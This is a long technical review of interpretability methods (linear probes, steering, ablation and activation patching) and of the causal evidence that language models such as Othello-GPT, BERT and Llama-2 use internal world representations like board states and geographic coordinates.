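# Causal evidence for world representations in pretrained language models

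## What probes read and what interventions change

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training adjusts the network's weights, billions of numbers in a large model, until those probabilities fit a huge collection of text. Although the network is trained only on text, researchers can use a simple formula to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the network's internal values as it processes the city's name. Similar formulas recover the year a song was released or which box holds which object in a story.

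Even if a formula can extract a position from a network's internal values, the network may not use that position. When the network answers a question about distance, a later stage of the computation might use the position or produce the answer from familiar phrases. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from recordings alone, so they also alter the internal values mid-computation and check whether the output changes as the altered fact would require. In models trained on ordinary text, the information a formula can extract has often differed from the information researchers can alter to change the output.

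### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has 4,096 entries in the smallest of Meta's Llama-2 models and 8,192 in the largest. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) is the usual reference for this view of the architecture.

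Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) do the adding. An attention head carries information between tokens: at the last word of "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head can fetch what earlier layers wrote at "Tower". An MLP works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and writes a fixed vector back in proportion to the result. With x for the stream at one token, a layer does this:

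x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then normalises the logits to get probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum, any linear readout of it splits into a contribution from each component. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used this property in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* to trace where a readout comes from. The same design makes editing harder, because several layers may write the same fact and several may read it. A change at one layer can therefore lose its effect when later layers get the original information from a place the experimenter did not edit.

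### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a property from a network's activations, the values the network computes while processing an input. Probes are usually linear, computing ŷ = w·h + b from an activation vector h, with the weights w and constant b fitted on labelled examples. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of place names through Llama-2 and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted probes to predict each place's true coordinates, penalising large weights to limit memorisation.

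Researchers judge a probe by its performance on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. For numerical properties, the standard score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations from the mean. For example, if three held-out cities are at latitudes 10, 30 and 50 and the probe predicts 14, 30 and 46, the squared errors sum to 32, the squared deviations sum to 800, and R² is 0.96. Predicting the mean every time gives an R² of 0, and less accurate predictions give a negative R². Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on the largest Llama-2 model reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

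A probe that predicts categories is scored by its accuracy, the share of held-out examples it labels correctly. Accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Emergent World Representations* by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), a study of the board game Othello, a probe that always predicts "empty" would label about 53% of squares correctly, and a linear probe on a network with random weights labeled over 70% correctly.

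When a probe succeeds on held-out examples, the property is decodable, but the model may not represent it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with block letters thrown into a pond. Good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, though the pond represents nothing. The decoded property may also play no role in the model's computation. If the activations have two parts and the rest of the network uses only one, a probe may find a perfect map in the other part, and that map would have no effect on any output.

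### Three ways to intervene

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run:

h → h + αd

Here d is a direction, often one supplied by a probe, and α sets the size of the push. If the stream had just two entries, h = (2, 1), and some property grew along d = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one, the reading h·d would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 3 would change the stream to (3.8, 3.4) and raise the reading to 5. A reading along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to d, would stay at 1. But the reading for any property whose direction is not at right angles to d would change too, which is one reason to check outputs that ought to stay the same. A large α can also push the stream far outside the range the network normally produces, and then a changed answer may only reflect damage.

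Ablation removes something. To remove a direction d of length one, the experimenter projects it out:

h → h − (h·d)d

In the same example, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose reading along d is 0. After one direction is removed, the property can often still be decoded along others. Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a probe, projects out what it found, trains a new probe on the remainder, and repeats until little linear information about the property is left. If the network's performance then drops, the removed information presumably mattered. Elazar and colleagues based a test on this reasoning, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still cites that test as the step from showing that information can be decoded to showing that the network uses it.

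Cruder ablations set a neuron or a whole head to zero, or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Ablation of any kind is a less specific test than steering because it can show that the network relied on what was removed, but isn't designed to produce a particular new answer.

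Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard design:

- In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations.
- In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records its output.
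- In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activations at one site (a layer, a head, a token position) replaced by the saved ones: h_corrupted → h_clean.

If the patched run favours "Paris", the site carries information that affects the answer. A common measure is the logit difference, the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If the difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the rescaled value is (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8, or 0.75.

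A patch needs no probe, but it moves everything at the site that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. For example, it traces the landmark if one prompt names the Colosseum and the other the Louvre, but the language if one prompt is an Italian translation of the other. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that handle factual recall, adding random noise to the subject's tokens produced peaks two to five times as high as replacing the subject with a similar one.

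The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, because restoring one component has no effect if the answer also requires another, and corrupting one has no effect if another can replace it. Real networks contain backup heads that become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation would badly understate the original component's role.

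### Representations, models and causes

A world representation is a pattern in a model's activations that varies systematically with some fact about the world the text describes. A full world model also predicts how one state leads to the next. In a board game, for example, a representation could record which squares hold which discs, and a full world model would also predict the board's state after a given move.

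The literature does not use "world model" consistently. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, apply the term to the represented state alone and leave the effects of actions to later work. Gurnee and Tegmark more cautiously called their maps and timelines ingredients of a world model, not a dynamic causal one. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a standard that matches the fuller sense, which includes dynamics. It studies networks that simulate a world forward on their own, and requires an edit to produce the intended later trajectory, not just change the next readout.

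In a stricter sense, a pattern counts as a representation only if it contributes causally to the model's predictions. Millière and Buckner give the philosophical version, with three conditions: the pattern must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of being wrong. Ordinary probing provides evidence only about the first condition.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg put the causal condition in mathematical form. Let g(h) be the probe's reading of the activations, F(h) the output that the rest of the network computes from them, and q a function that picks out one aspect of that output. The representation is causal if some function r satisfies, at least approximately,

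q(F(h)) = r(g(h))

The equation means that the probe's reading is enough to predict that aspect of the output. It should also hold for activations that no real input produces, which researchers can check with interventions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained on Amazon reviews. Its value tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Holding it at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made the text positive. The neuron is causal but not complete, because it does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a system like ChatGPT.

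### Why Othello became the yardstick

Most later work is compared with an experiment by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, who trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello instead of ordinary text. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model's input was only a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The move it ranked highest was illegal just 0.01% of the time. A version trained on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of just 0.02%, so memory of past games cannot explain the result.

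Nonlinear probes recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different disc, and let the model finish its computation. They made the change at the latest move and repeated it over several layers so that later computation would not restore the old board. The rules determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so the researchers could count errors exactly, both illegal moves among the model's top choices and legal moves missing from them. Scored against the altered board, the model's predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is harder to explain away because the model cannot have seen such boards in training.

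Linear probes had failed in that study, with errors above 20%. Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the network encodes pieces as "mine" and "yours", which swap at every move, rather than as black and white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding the probe's direction to the residual stream cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Steering with a probe direction has since become routine in this setting. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used it on transformers trained on several variants of the game at once. They found that a probe fitted to one variant could edit boards in another almost as well as that variant's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

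The experiment is well regarded because, unusually, the true board is known at every move, the rules determine what the model should predict after an edit, and the predictions did follow the edit. Even here, the model does not always use what a probe can decode. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that editing the board in the last layers no longer changed the move, although probes there were close to their best accuracy. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of a game the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board correctly, which suggests that it uses shortcuts as well as the board representation. Edits still worked on late positions, with 0.11 errors on average.

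A network can have a board representation that causally affects its moves and still lack a full model of the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe a finding by Vafa and colleagues about a version trained on championship games. It would predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. Cao and colleagues also show that linear probes on the version trained on random games can separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of rule violation. They have not tested whether editing the directions these probes found changes anything, and leave that to future work.

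### From a board game to ordinary text

Li, Hopkins and colleagues ended by asking whether their Othello result would carry over to models of natural language. Natural language lacks much of what made Othello convenient to study, including a known true state. If an experimenter shifts a city's decoded longitude by twenty degrees, the model's answers about its time zone should perhaps change and its answer about the mayor's name should not, but no set of rules specifies which outputs depend on longitude. A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because the model may answer the chosen question without using the edited representation.

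Word co-occurrence also carries a good deal of information about the world. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to static word vectors, which record only which words appear near each other in a corpus. On Gurnee and Tegmark's set of places, these probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2. The language model is clearly better, but the word-vector result makes its probe's success weaker evidence of an internal map than it first appears. Barenholtz states that his comparison does not address causal experiments, which is a reason to want more of them.

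Ordinary training may also not produce representations that the model relies on. Othello-GPT only had to predict moves in a single board game. Millière and Buckner point out that a general language model would need text that conveys the relevant structure and enough pressure from next-token prediction to learn it, and that neither is guaranteed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that a general-purpose system can at most have a local world model, which works for some inputs but not others.

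Two recent studies of pretrained models found that the information a probe uses does not always control the model's behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear methods could recover the broader category a term belongs to, and whether the same directions controlled the words the model predicted. Across four models, accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. The causal score, which measures that control, was between 0.35 and 0.7 in most settings, but Qwen3 14B often combined reasonable accuracy with weak control. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes truthful from deceptive answers, and split the activations it reads into separate features. Many of the features with the most weight in the probe had little effect on the model's behaviour, while a smaller set influenced both the probe's output and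 the model's behaviour.

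## When a representation counts as used

When researchers edit a model's activations and get the answer they wanted, they usually conclude that the model uses the property they edited. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The edit changed the property and nothing else that affects the output.
2. The edited state is one the model could reach by reading some text.
3. The output moved as the property predicts.

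Each premise can be false in an experiment that looks like a success.

### An edit that moves two things at once

A model with a two-number state is enough to break the first premise. Suppose the state at a city's name is x = (latitude, country code), and that the two numbers are equal for every city in the data. The rest of the network reads only the second number:

output = x₂

Latitude therefore has no effect on anything. A researcher who does not know this fits a linear probe for latitude and gets w = (½, ½). This probe recovers latitude exactly, because ½a + ½a = a. The probe (1, 0) would be equally accurate, but the usual penalty on large weights favours (½, ½) because it is the shorter vector.

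Adding 4w to x = (2, 2) gives (4, 4) and raises both the probe's reading and the output from 2 to 4. The output rises only because adding 4w changes the country code along with the latitude. Changing the latitude alone, to (4, 2), leaves the output at 2. The matching rise in the probe's reading and the output therefore doesn't show that the model uses the latitude.

Ablation and patching mislead in the same way here. Projecting out the probe's direction turns (2, 2) into (0, 0), which wrecks the output, and patching in the state of a city at 4 gives (4, 4) again. To expose the problem, an edit has to make the two numbers differ. Adding (1, −1) gives (3, 1). The probe still reads 2 but the output falls to 1, so the reading does not determine the output. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which coordinate is which. The nearest equivalent is to use inputs in which the property and its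 companion do not vary together, such as Milan and Palermo, which are in the same country but about seven degrees of latitude apart.

Some researchers put numbers on the first premise. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, call an edit complete to the extent that the target property changes as intended, and selective to the extent that other properties stay as they were. In "The keys by the old cabinet are", an edit to the number of the subject should turn "are" into "is" and leave the number of "cabinet" alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines the two scores, each between 0 and 1, into their harmonic mean:

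reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of 0. An edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. However, selectivity only covers properties that researchers thought to measure. In the latitude example, a researcher who never considered country codes would see nothing wrong.

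Khorasani and colleagues think probes are part of the problem, because a probe's dividing line between singular and plural may not be the one the model uses. They compute the edit from the model's own word scores instead. This helps change the output, but it makes a successful edit weaker evidence that the model represents grammatical number. At the last layer, their edit adds the output vector of the wanted word and subtracts that of the unwanted one, which would raise the wanted word's score even in a model that had no representation of grammatical number.

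### States that no text produces

An edit can also produce the right answer through a pathway the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit isn't connected to the output, the second is connected but always 0, and the third carries the signal.

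A patch can also copy information along a single direction instead of copying a whole unit. For example, we can patch the state for input 1, (1, 0, 1), with information from the state for input 3, (3, 0, 3), only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The states differ by 2 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the patch spreads that difference evenly over both, giving (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as the network's output for input 3. However, the third unit still holds 1, and the second unit now holds a value that no input gives it.

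Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces a desired output. In one MLP layer, patching along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. Patching the entire layer, which contains that direction, strengthened the preference by 8%. When they discarded the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the effect dropped to 13.5%.

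Researchers dispute how much weight this deserves. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) contests the interpretation, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their three-unit network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the suspicious direction the genuine one. They also found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that seemed faithful to the model's computation, and they argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem. This is somewhat reassuring, because most experiments on world representations edit the residual stream.

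Interventions commonly push a model's internal states outside the range that natural inputs produce, often without harm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods all did this, including steering along the average difference between two classes. The change has no effect on the output if it lies along directions that later layers ignore. It matters when it activates part of the network that would otherwise stay inactive. In a small circuit built for the paper, adding the average difference flipped one input to the other class only through a unit that was inactive on every natural input of either class. Whether this invalidates an experiment depends on the claim. The route an edit takes may not matter if the goal is only to control the model, but it does matter for a claim that the model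 itself uses the representation.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily interventions find such routes. They added hidden pathways to four pretrained models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81–100% of DAS's successful edits depended on the added pathways, for three of the four kinds of pathway tested. Measuring how far an edited state lies from natural ones did not work as a safeguard, because on this task edits that succeeded through an added pathway tended to produce states closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did.

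In the same models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions appeared to rely on abnormal activity in later neurons. This is reassuring only about abnormality in which individual neurons leave their usual range. When Liu and Chen tested their detector on the planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of such cases, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

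### How far the output should move

A larger change in the output is not better evidence for the third premise, although that premise seems the easiest to check because the output is visible. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares patches of a trained direction with patches of the whole state at the same place. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, patching a direction trained with DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Some researchers had taken such results as a sign that DAS isolates a concept more cleanly than the full state does.

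Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. So if patching one direction moves the answer by +5 and patching the whole state moves it by only +2, the rest of the state must be moving it by about −3. The direction alone has a larger effect than the network produces when it reads the other input. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the network's own state instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. The whole-state patch requires no training and very little compute, so there is little reason to omit it.

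Researchers fit a probe to labels such as latitude, without using the model's outputs. If shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction then changes the outputs as expected, the result confirms a prediction that could have failed. A DAS direction is trained on the outputs themselves, so getting the right output on similar prompts is much less surprising, and the direction needs to be tested on a different kind of question.

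### Four grades of evidence

Interventions on world representations vary in how much of the argument they test. Four grades cover most of them:

- Disruption: removing the representation makes the model worse at the task.
- Shift: editing the representation moves probabilities in the predicted direction, though the model's top answer may stay the same.
- Control: the output takes the value that the experimenter chose.
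- Transfer: answers to other questions that depend on the property change too, without a further edit.

Suppose an experimenter edits a model's representation of a city's latitude to move the city north. The result is a shift if the model only gives "north" a higher probability than before, and control if it states the latitude the experimenter chose. It is transfer if the edit also changes the model's answers about whether the city lies north of Rome and how long its midsummer days are, but not its answer about who the mayor is.

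An intervention can shift a model's preference but rarely change its choice. The MLP direction in GPT-2 that removed nearly half of the preference for the correct name changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering that works on average often has no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular prompts. Steering was more reliable when the examples used to build the steering vector gave similar directions. Experimenters should therefore report the share of items that shifted as intended, as well as the mean shift.

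Transfer to other questions is the result least likely to occur by accident, provided those questions separate the property from whatever correlates with it. In the two-number model, a second output about climate that also depended on the country code would change exactly as expected after the edit, even though the model still didn't use latitude. Asking which of two Italian cities lies further north would be a much better test, because both cities have the same country code.

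A model can also reach a higher grade while failing a lower one. If it holds two copies of a fact, removing one may not affect the model's answer, but a large enough change to that copy can still override the other and determine the answer. The Othello edits achieved control, and came close to transfer, because changing one disc altered the legality of several moves at once.

### Removal and its side effects

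Disruption has the longest history in language research, mostly through amnesic probing. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection to remove a grammatical property from the final vectors of BERT, an early transformer that learned to fill in missing words. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions to see how much damage any removal does. In a second control, they gave the deleted labels back and retrained the output layer to see whether the loss of that property explained the damage.

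Before any removal, BERT predicted words correctly 94% of the time. Removing information about coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered this to 62%, while random removal lowered it only to 90%. A probe could detect where phrases start with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property affected word prediction.

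This became a standard demonstration that decodable information can go unused, but the method can also remove too much other information, which the random control was meant to detect. To erase syntactic dependencies (which word is the subject or object of which), Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries, which left hardly any information of any kind. Accuracy fell to 7% after the targeted removal and to 12% after the random one.

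*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With the original removal method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three, so those two results were inconclusive. The paper then tested two methods that remove less. Mean projection removes one direction per category, found by subtracting the average vector of all other categories from that category's average. For dependencies, this meant removing 41 directions instead of several hundred. Accuracy fell from 94% to 79%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered accuracy to 87%. So BERT does use dependency information, but removing it lowers accuracy by around 7 to 15 points, rather than the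 87 points the original experiment suggested.

Even with precise removal, amnesic probing tests only whether removing a property disrupts the model's output, whereas patching, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, tests for sufficiency. In the two-number model, removing the probe's direction ruins the output, and restoring latitude would repair it because latitude and country code are equal. A property the model never uses could therefore pass both of Elazar and colleagues' controls.

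### Calibrating a steering experiment

Steering can do more than disrupt a model's output, but its results depend on choices that papers often don't state. The simplest control is to steer with random directions of the same length. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven models from one language to another along a direction that separates the two. In Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5-2B model, this made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length.

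Comparing the result with a change of the same size in a random direction rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. It does not rule out the failure in the latitude example, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to both latitude and country code. A stricter comparison uses the direction for something closely related, such as another city or another attribute of the same city.

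The strength of the push also needs a common unit. A push of length 10 is a fifth of a residual-stream vector of length 50 but only a twentieth of one of length 200, and lengths differ between models and layers. Expressing the strength as a fraction c of the vector's own length ‖h‖ makes experiments easier to compare:

h → h + c‖h‖d

where d has length one. Researchers must then choose c and the layer. If they try every combination and report the best, part of the effect is luck, so they should choose on some items and measure on others. Finally, the model should still be writing sensible text. Srivastav checked for repetition, compared the meaning of steered and unsteered answers, and gave the steered models school science questions. Strong pushes in late layers tended to produce repetitive or broken text.

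Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, showed how much these choices matter by auditing 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 24 concepts, such as Paris, Einstein or freedom, they averaged the residual stream over sentences about the concept and subtracted the average over neutral sentences. They added the resulting direction while the model read neutral prompts, and measured whether words related to the concept gained probability relative to words for a matched concept. For Paris, they compared words like "Eiffel" with words for Tokyo. A concept passed if its own direction raised this contrast, the matched concept's direction reversed it, and random directions did neither. The audit also decoded the coordinates of cities in all 17 models, but without intervening.

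Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the same nominal steering push ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's length, with no clear relation to model size. With these uncalibrated settings, steering seemed to work steadily better as model size increased, which is the kind of curve that people report as an emergent ability.

When Wu and colleagues expressed strength as a fraction of the stream's length and chose layer and strength on held-out concepts, the effect was positive at every size, but the trend was no longer significant. The estimated slope was +0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this interval is compatible with a moderate increase, but their audit shows that the original curve was not evidence for one. Correcting any one of the units, the choice of layer and strength, or the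 way of scoring the output was enough to remove the trend.

The choice of layer and strength alone could make steering look erratic. With a single hand-picked setting for all five models, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed, from the smallest model to the largest. With settings chosen on held-out concepts, 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75% passed. Every model did best when steered at about 80% of its depth, but the hand-picked layer was at two thirds.

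The effect grew as the intervention got stronger, up to a point, and then declined. An example from Llama-3.1-8B shows why. At a strength of c = 0.2, the Paris direction turned a story about a woman drinking her morning coffee into one with a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower outside her window. At c = 0.35, the model just repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France".

This example also raises doubt about the audit's numbers. Its main search covered strengths from 0.25 to 4, and its search on the largest models covered 0.5 to 2, so most of the settings it scored were stronger than the one that destroyed this story. The strength at which text breaks down varies between concepts, but the score compared only probabilities and would not have detected broken text. By the grades above, the audit is solid evidence of a shift but offers only examples of control. It also concerns what the model talks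 about, and making a model mention Paris is easier than making it treat a particular city as being in France.

Wu and colleagues also intervened on individual MLP neurons, fixing the values of those that responded most selectively to a concept. This degraded the text without making it mention the concept, whereas using a direction spread over many neurons did. This was partly because the neurons were less selective than they had seemed. In one model, a standard measure of how well a neuron separates its concept from others fell from about 6 on the examples used to pick the neurons to about 2 on new ones.

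### Brackets and borrowed grammar

The audit's directions had effects once the settings were right. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked instead for a property that can be decoded but has no effect when edited. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), with at least 20 bracket types. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open. The researchers examined three properties: depth (how many brackets are open), distance (how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure), and which open bracket must be closed next.

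Removing the direction for depth from the residual stream did not affect accuracy. Neither did removing the two main directions for distance, though removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. But blocking attention from a closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection. The model retrieves the right bracket with one attention link and does not seem to need a running count. The result is similar to that for the truth probe described earlier, whose heavily weighted features often had little effect on behaviour.

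Two details in the paper's appendix complicate this. On new strings like those it was trained on, the distance probe had an R² of −0.17, which is worse than guessing the average, so it is doubtful that distance was decodable at all. More importantly, the same probe directions did have an effect when they were removed from the vectors that attention compares to set its weights. Attention to the correct bracket then dropped by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason for the difference is that the probes read the output of the last layer, after the attention step, where information that guided attention can appear unused. An ablation with no effect shows that the model does not need the information at that place from then on, but the model may have used it earlier.

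Sharma and colleagues then repeated the study with English templates. Each sentence had a subject, up to three distracting nouns in prepositional phrases, and a slot for a verb that had to agree with the subject. The four small models they trained on these sentences were all right more than 99% of the time. In three of them, blocking the attention link from the verb slot to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth used the link in two layers, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both.

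That confirms the importance of the attention link, but it is much weaker evidence that decodable properties go unused in natural language. In this test, the number of distracting nouns was the counterpart of depth, and the paper reports how well a probe could decode it but not how removing it affected accuracy. The models were also newly trained on only the templates, which exclude the redundant cues of ordinary English. A model pretrained on ordinary text may rely on several of those cues at once.

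## Where places are on the map

When a language model reads the name of a city, its activations could record where the city lies, or only which country it belongs to. The country alone is enough to answer most questions about language, currency or government. A coordinate representation is a pattern that varies with latitude and longitude. Milan and Palermo are far apart in the same country, while San Diego and Tijuana are close together on opposite sides of a border. A coordinate representation should therefore separate Milan from Palermo but hardly separate San Diego from Tijuana, whereas a record of country membership would do the reverse.

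A linear probe can make the second kind of record look like the first. Suppose a model has one feature each for Japan, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe for longitude can then learn the weights

w = (140, 130, −60, −50)

which are roughly the average longitudes of the four countries, in degrees east. The probe puts every Japanese city at 140. Nothing in the model says that South Korea is close to Japan. The probe learned that from the researchers' labels.

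R² is only slightly lower for a probe that predicts each country's average position than for one that also locates places within countries. For example, suppose there are six cities, two in each of three countries, at latitudes 10 and 14, 30 and 34, and 50 and 54. A probe that predicts each country's average is off by 2 degrees every time, so its squared errors sum to 24. The squared deviations from the overall mean sum to 1,624, which gives an R² of 0.985. Most of the variation on a world map is between countries, so a probe can score very well without any information about positions within them.

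### The maps in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility about their own probes. They had three lists of places: 39,585 from around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The world list mixes cities with lakes, buildings and other landmarks, and leaves out places whose Wikipedia articles drew fewer than 5,000 views in three years. The New York list goes down to individual schools, churches and bridges. These are the scores on held-out places, from a layer about 60% of the way through each model:

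| Model | World R² | United States R² | New York City R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Larger models did better on all three lists. A more flexible, nonlinear probe hardly improved on the linear one (0.926 against 0.911 for the world list in the largest model). Asking for the coordinates before giving the name also made little difference, so the model seems to produce this information whenever it reads a place name. An earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), used linear probes to predict GPS coordinates from much smaller models and found only limited geographic information.

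Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probe relied on coordinates or only on country membership by training it without any places from one country, then testing it on that country. If the model had only country features, the probe's training data would not have included the missing country's feature, and the probe would have no basis for placing its cities. They scored the prediction for each place by its proximity error, the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to that place's true location than its own prediction is. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5.

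In the largest model, the error on the world list rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe's training data left out the country being tested. Leaving out a US state raised the error for US places from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised the error for New York places from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model probably has some geometry of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

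Gurnee and Tegmark rightly called this weak evidence, because a model with features for larger regions would also pass the test. If Portugal is missing from the probe's training set, a feature for the Iberian peninsula or southern Europe would still place Lisbon near Madrid. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features could explain the result. A related test was more successful. Leaving out a whole type of place, such as natural landmarks, raised the error only from 0.113 to 0.147. Whether the probe reads coordinates or regional features, the model uses much the same format for cities and mountains.

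### A map from word counts

It may seem surprising that a network trained on text should contain a map at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive one from the fact that nearby places tend to appear in the same passages. They begin with word embeddings, the kind of co-occurrence vectors that Barenholtz probed. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The vectors then depend on

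Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative for words that do so less often. The main assumption is that for place names, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the places.

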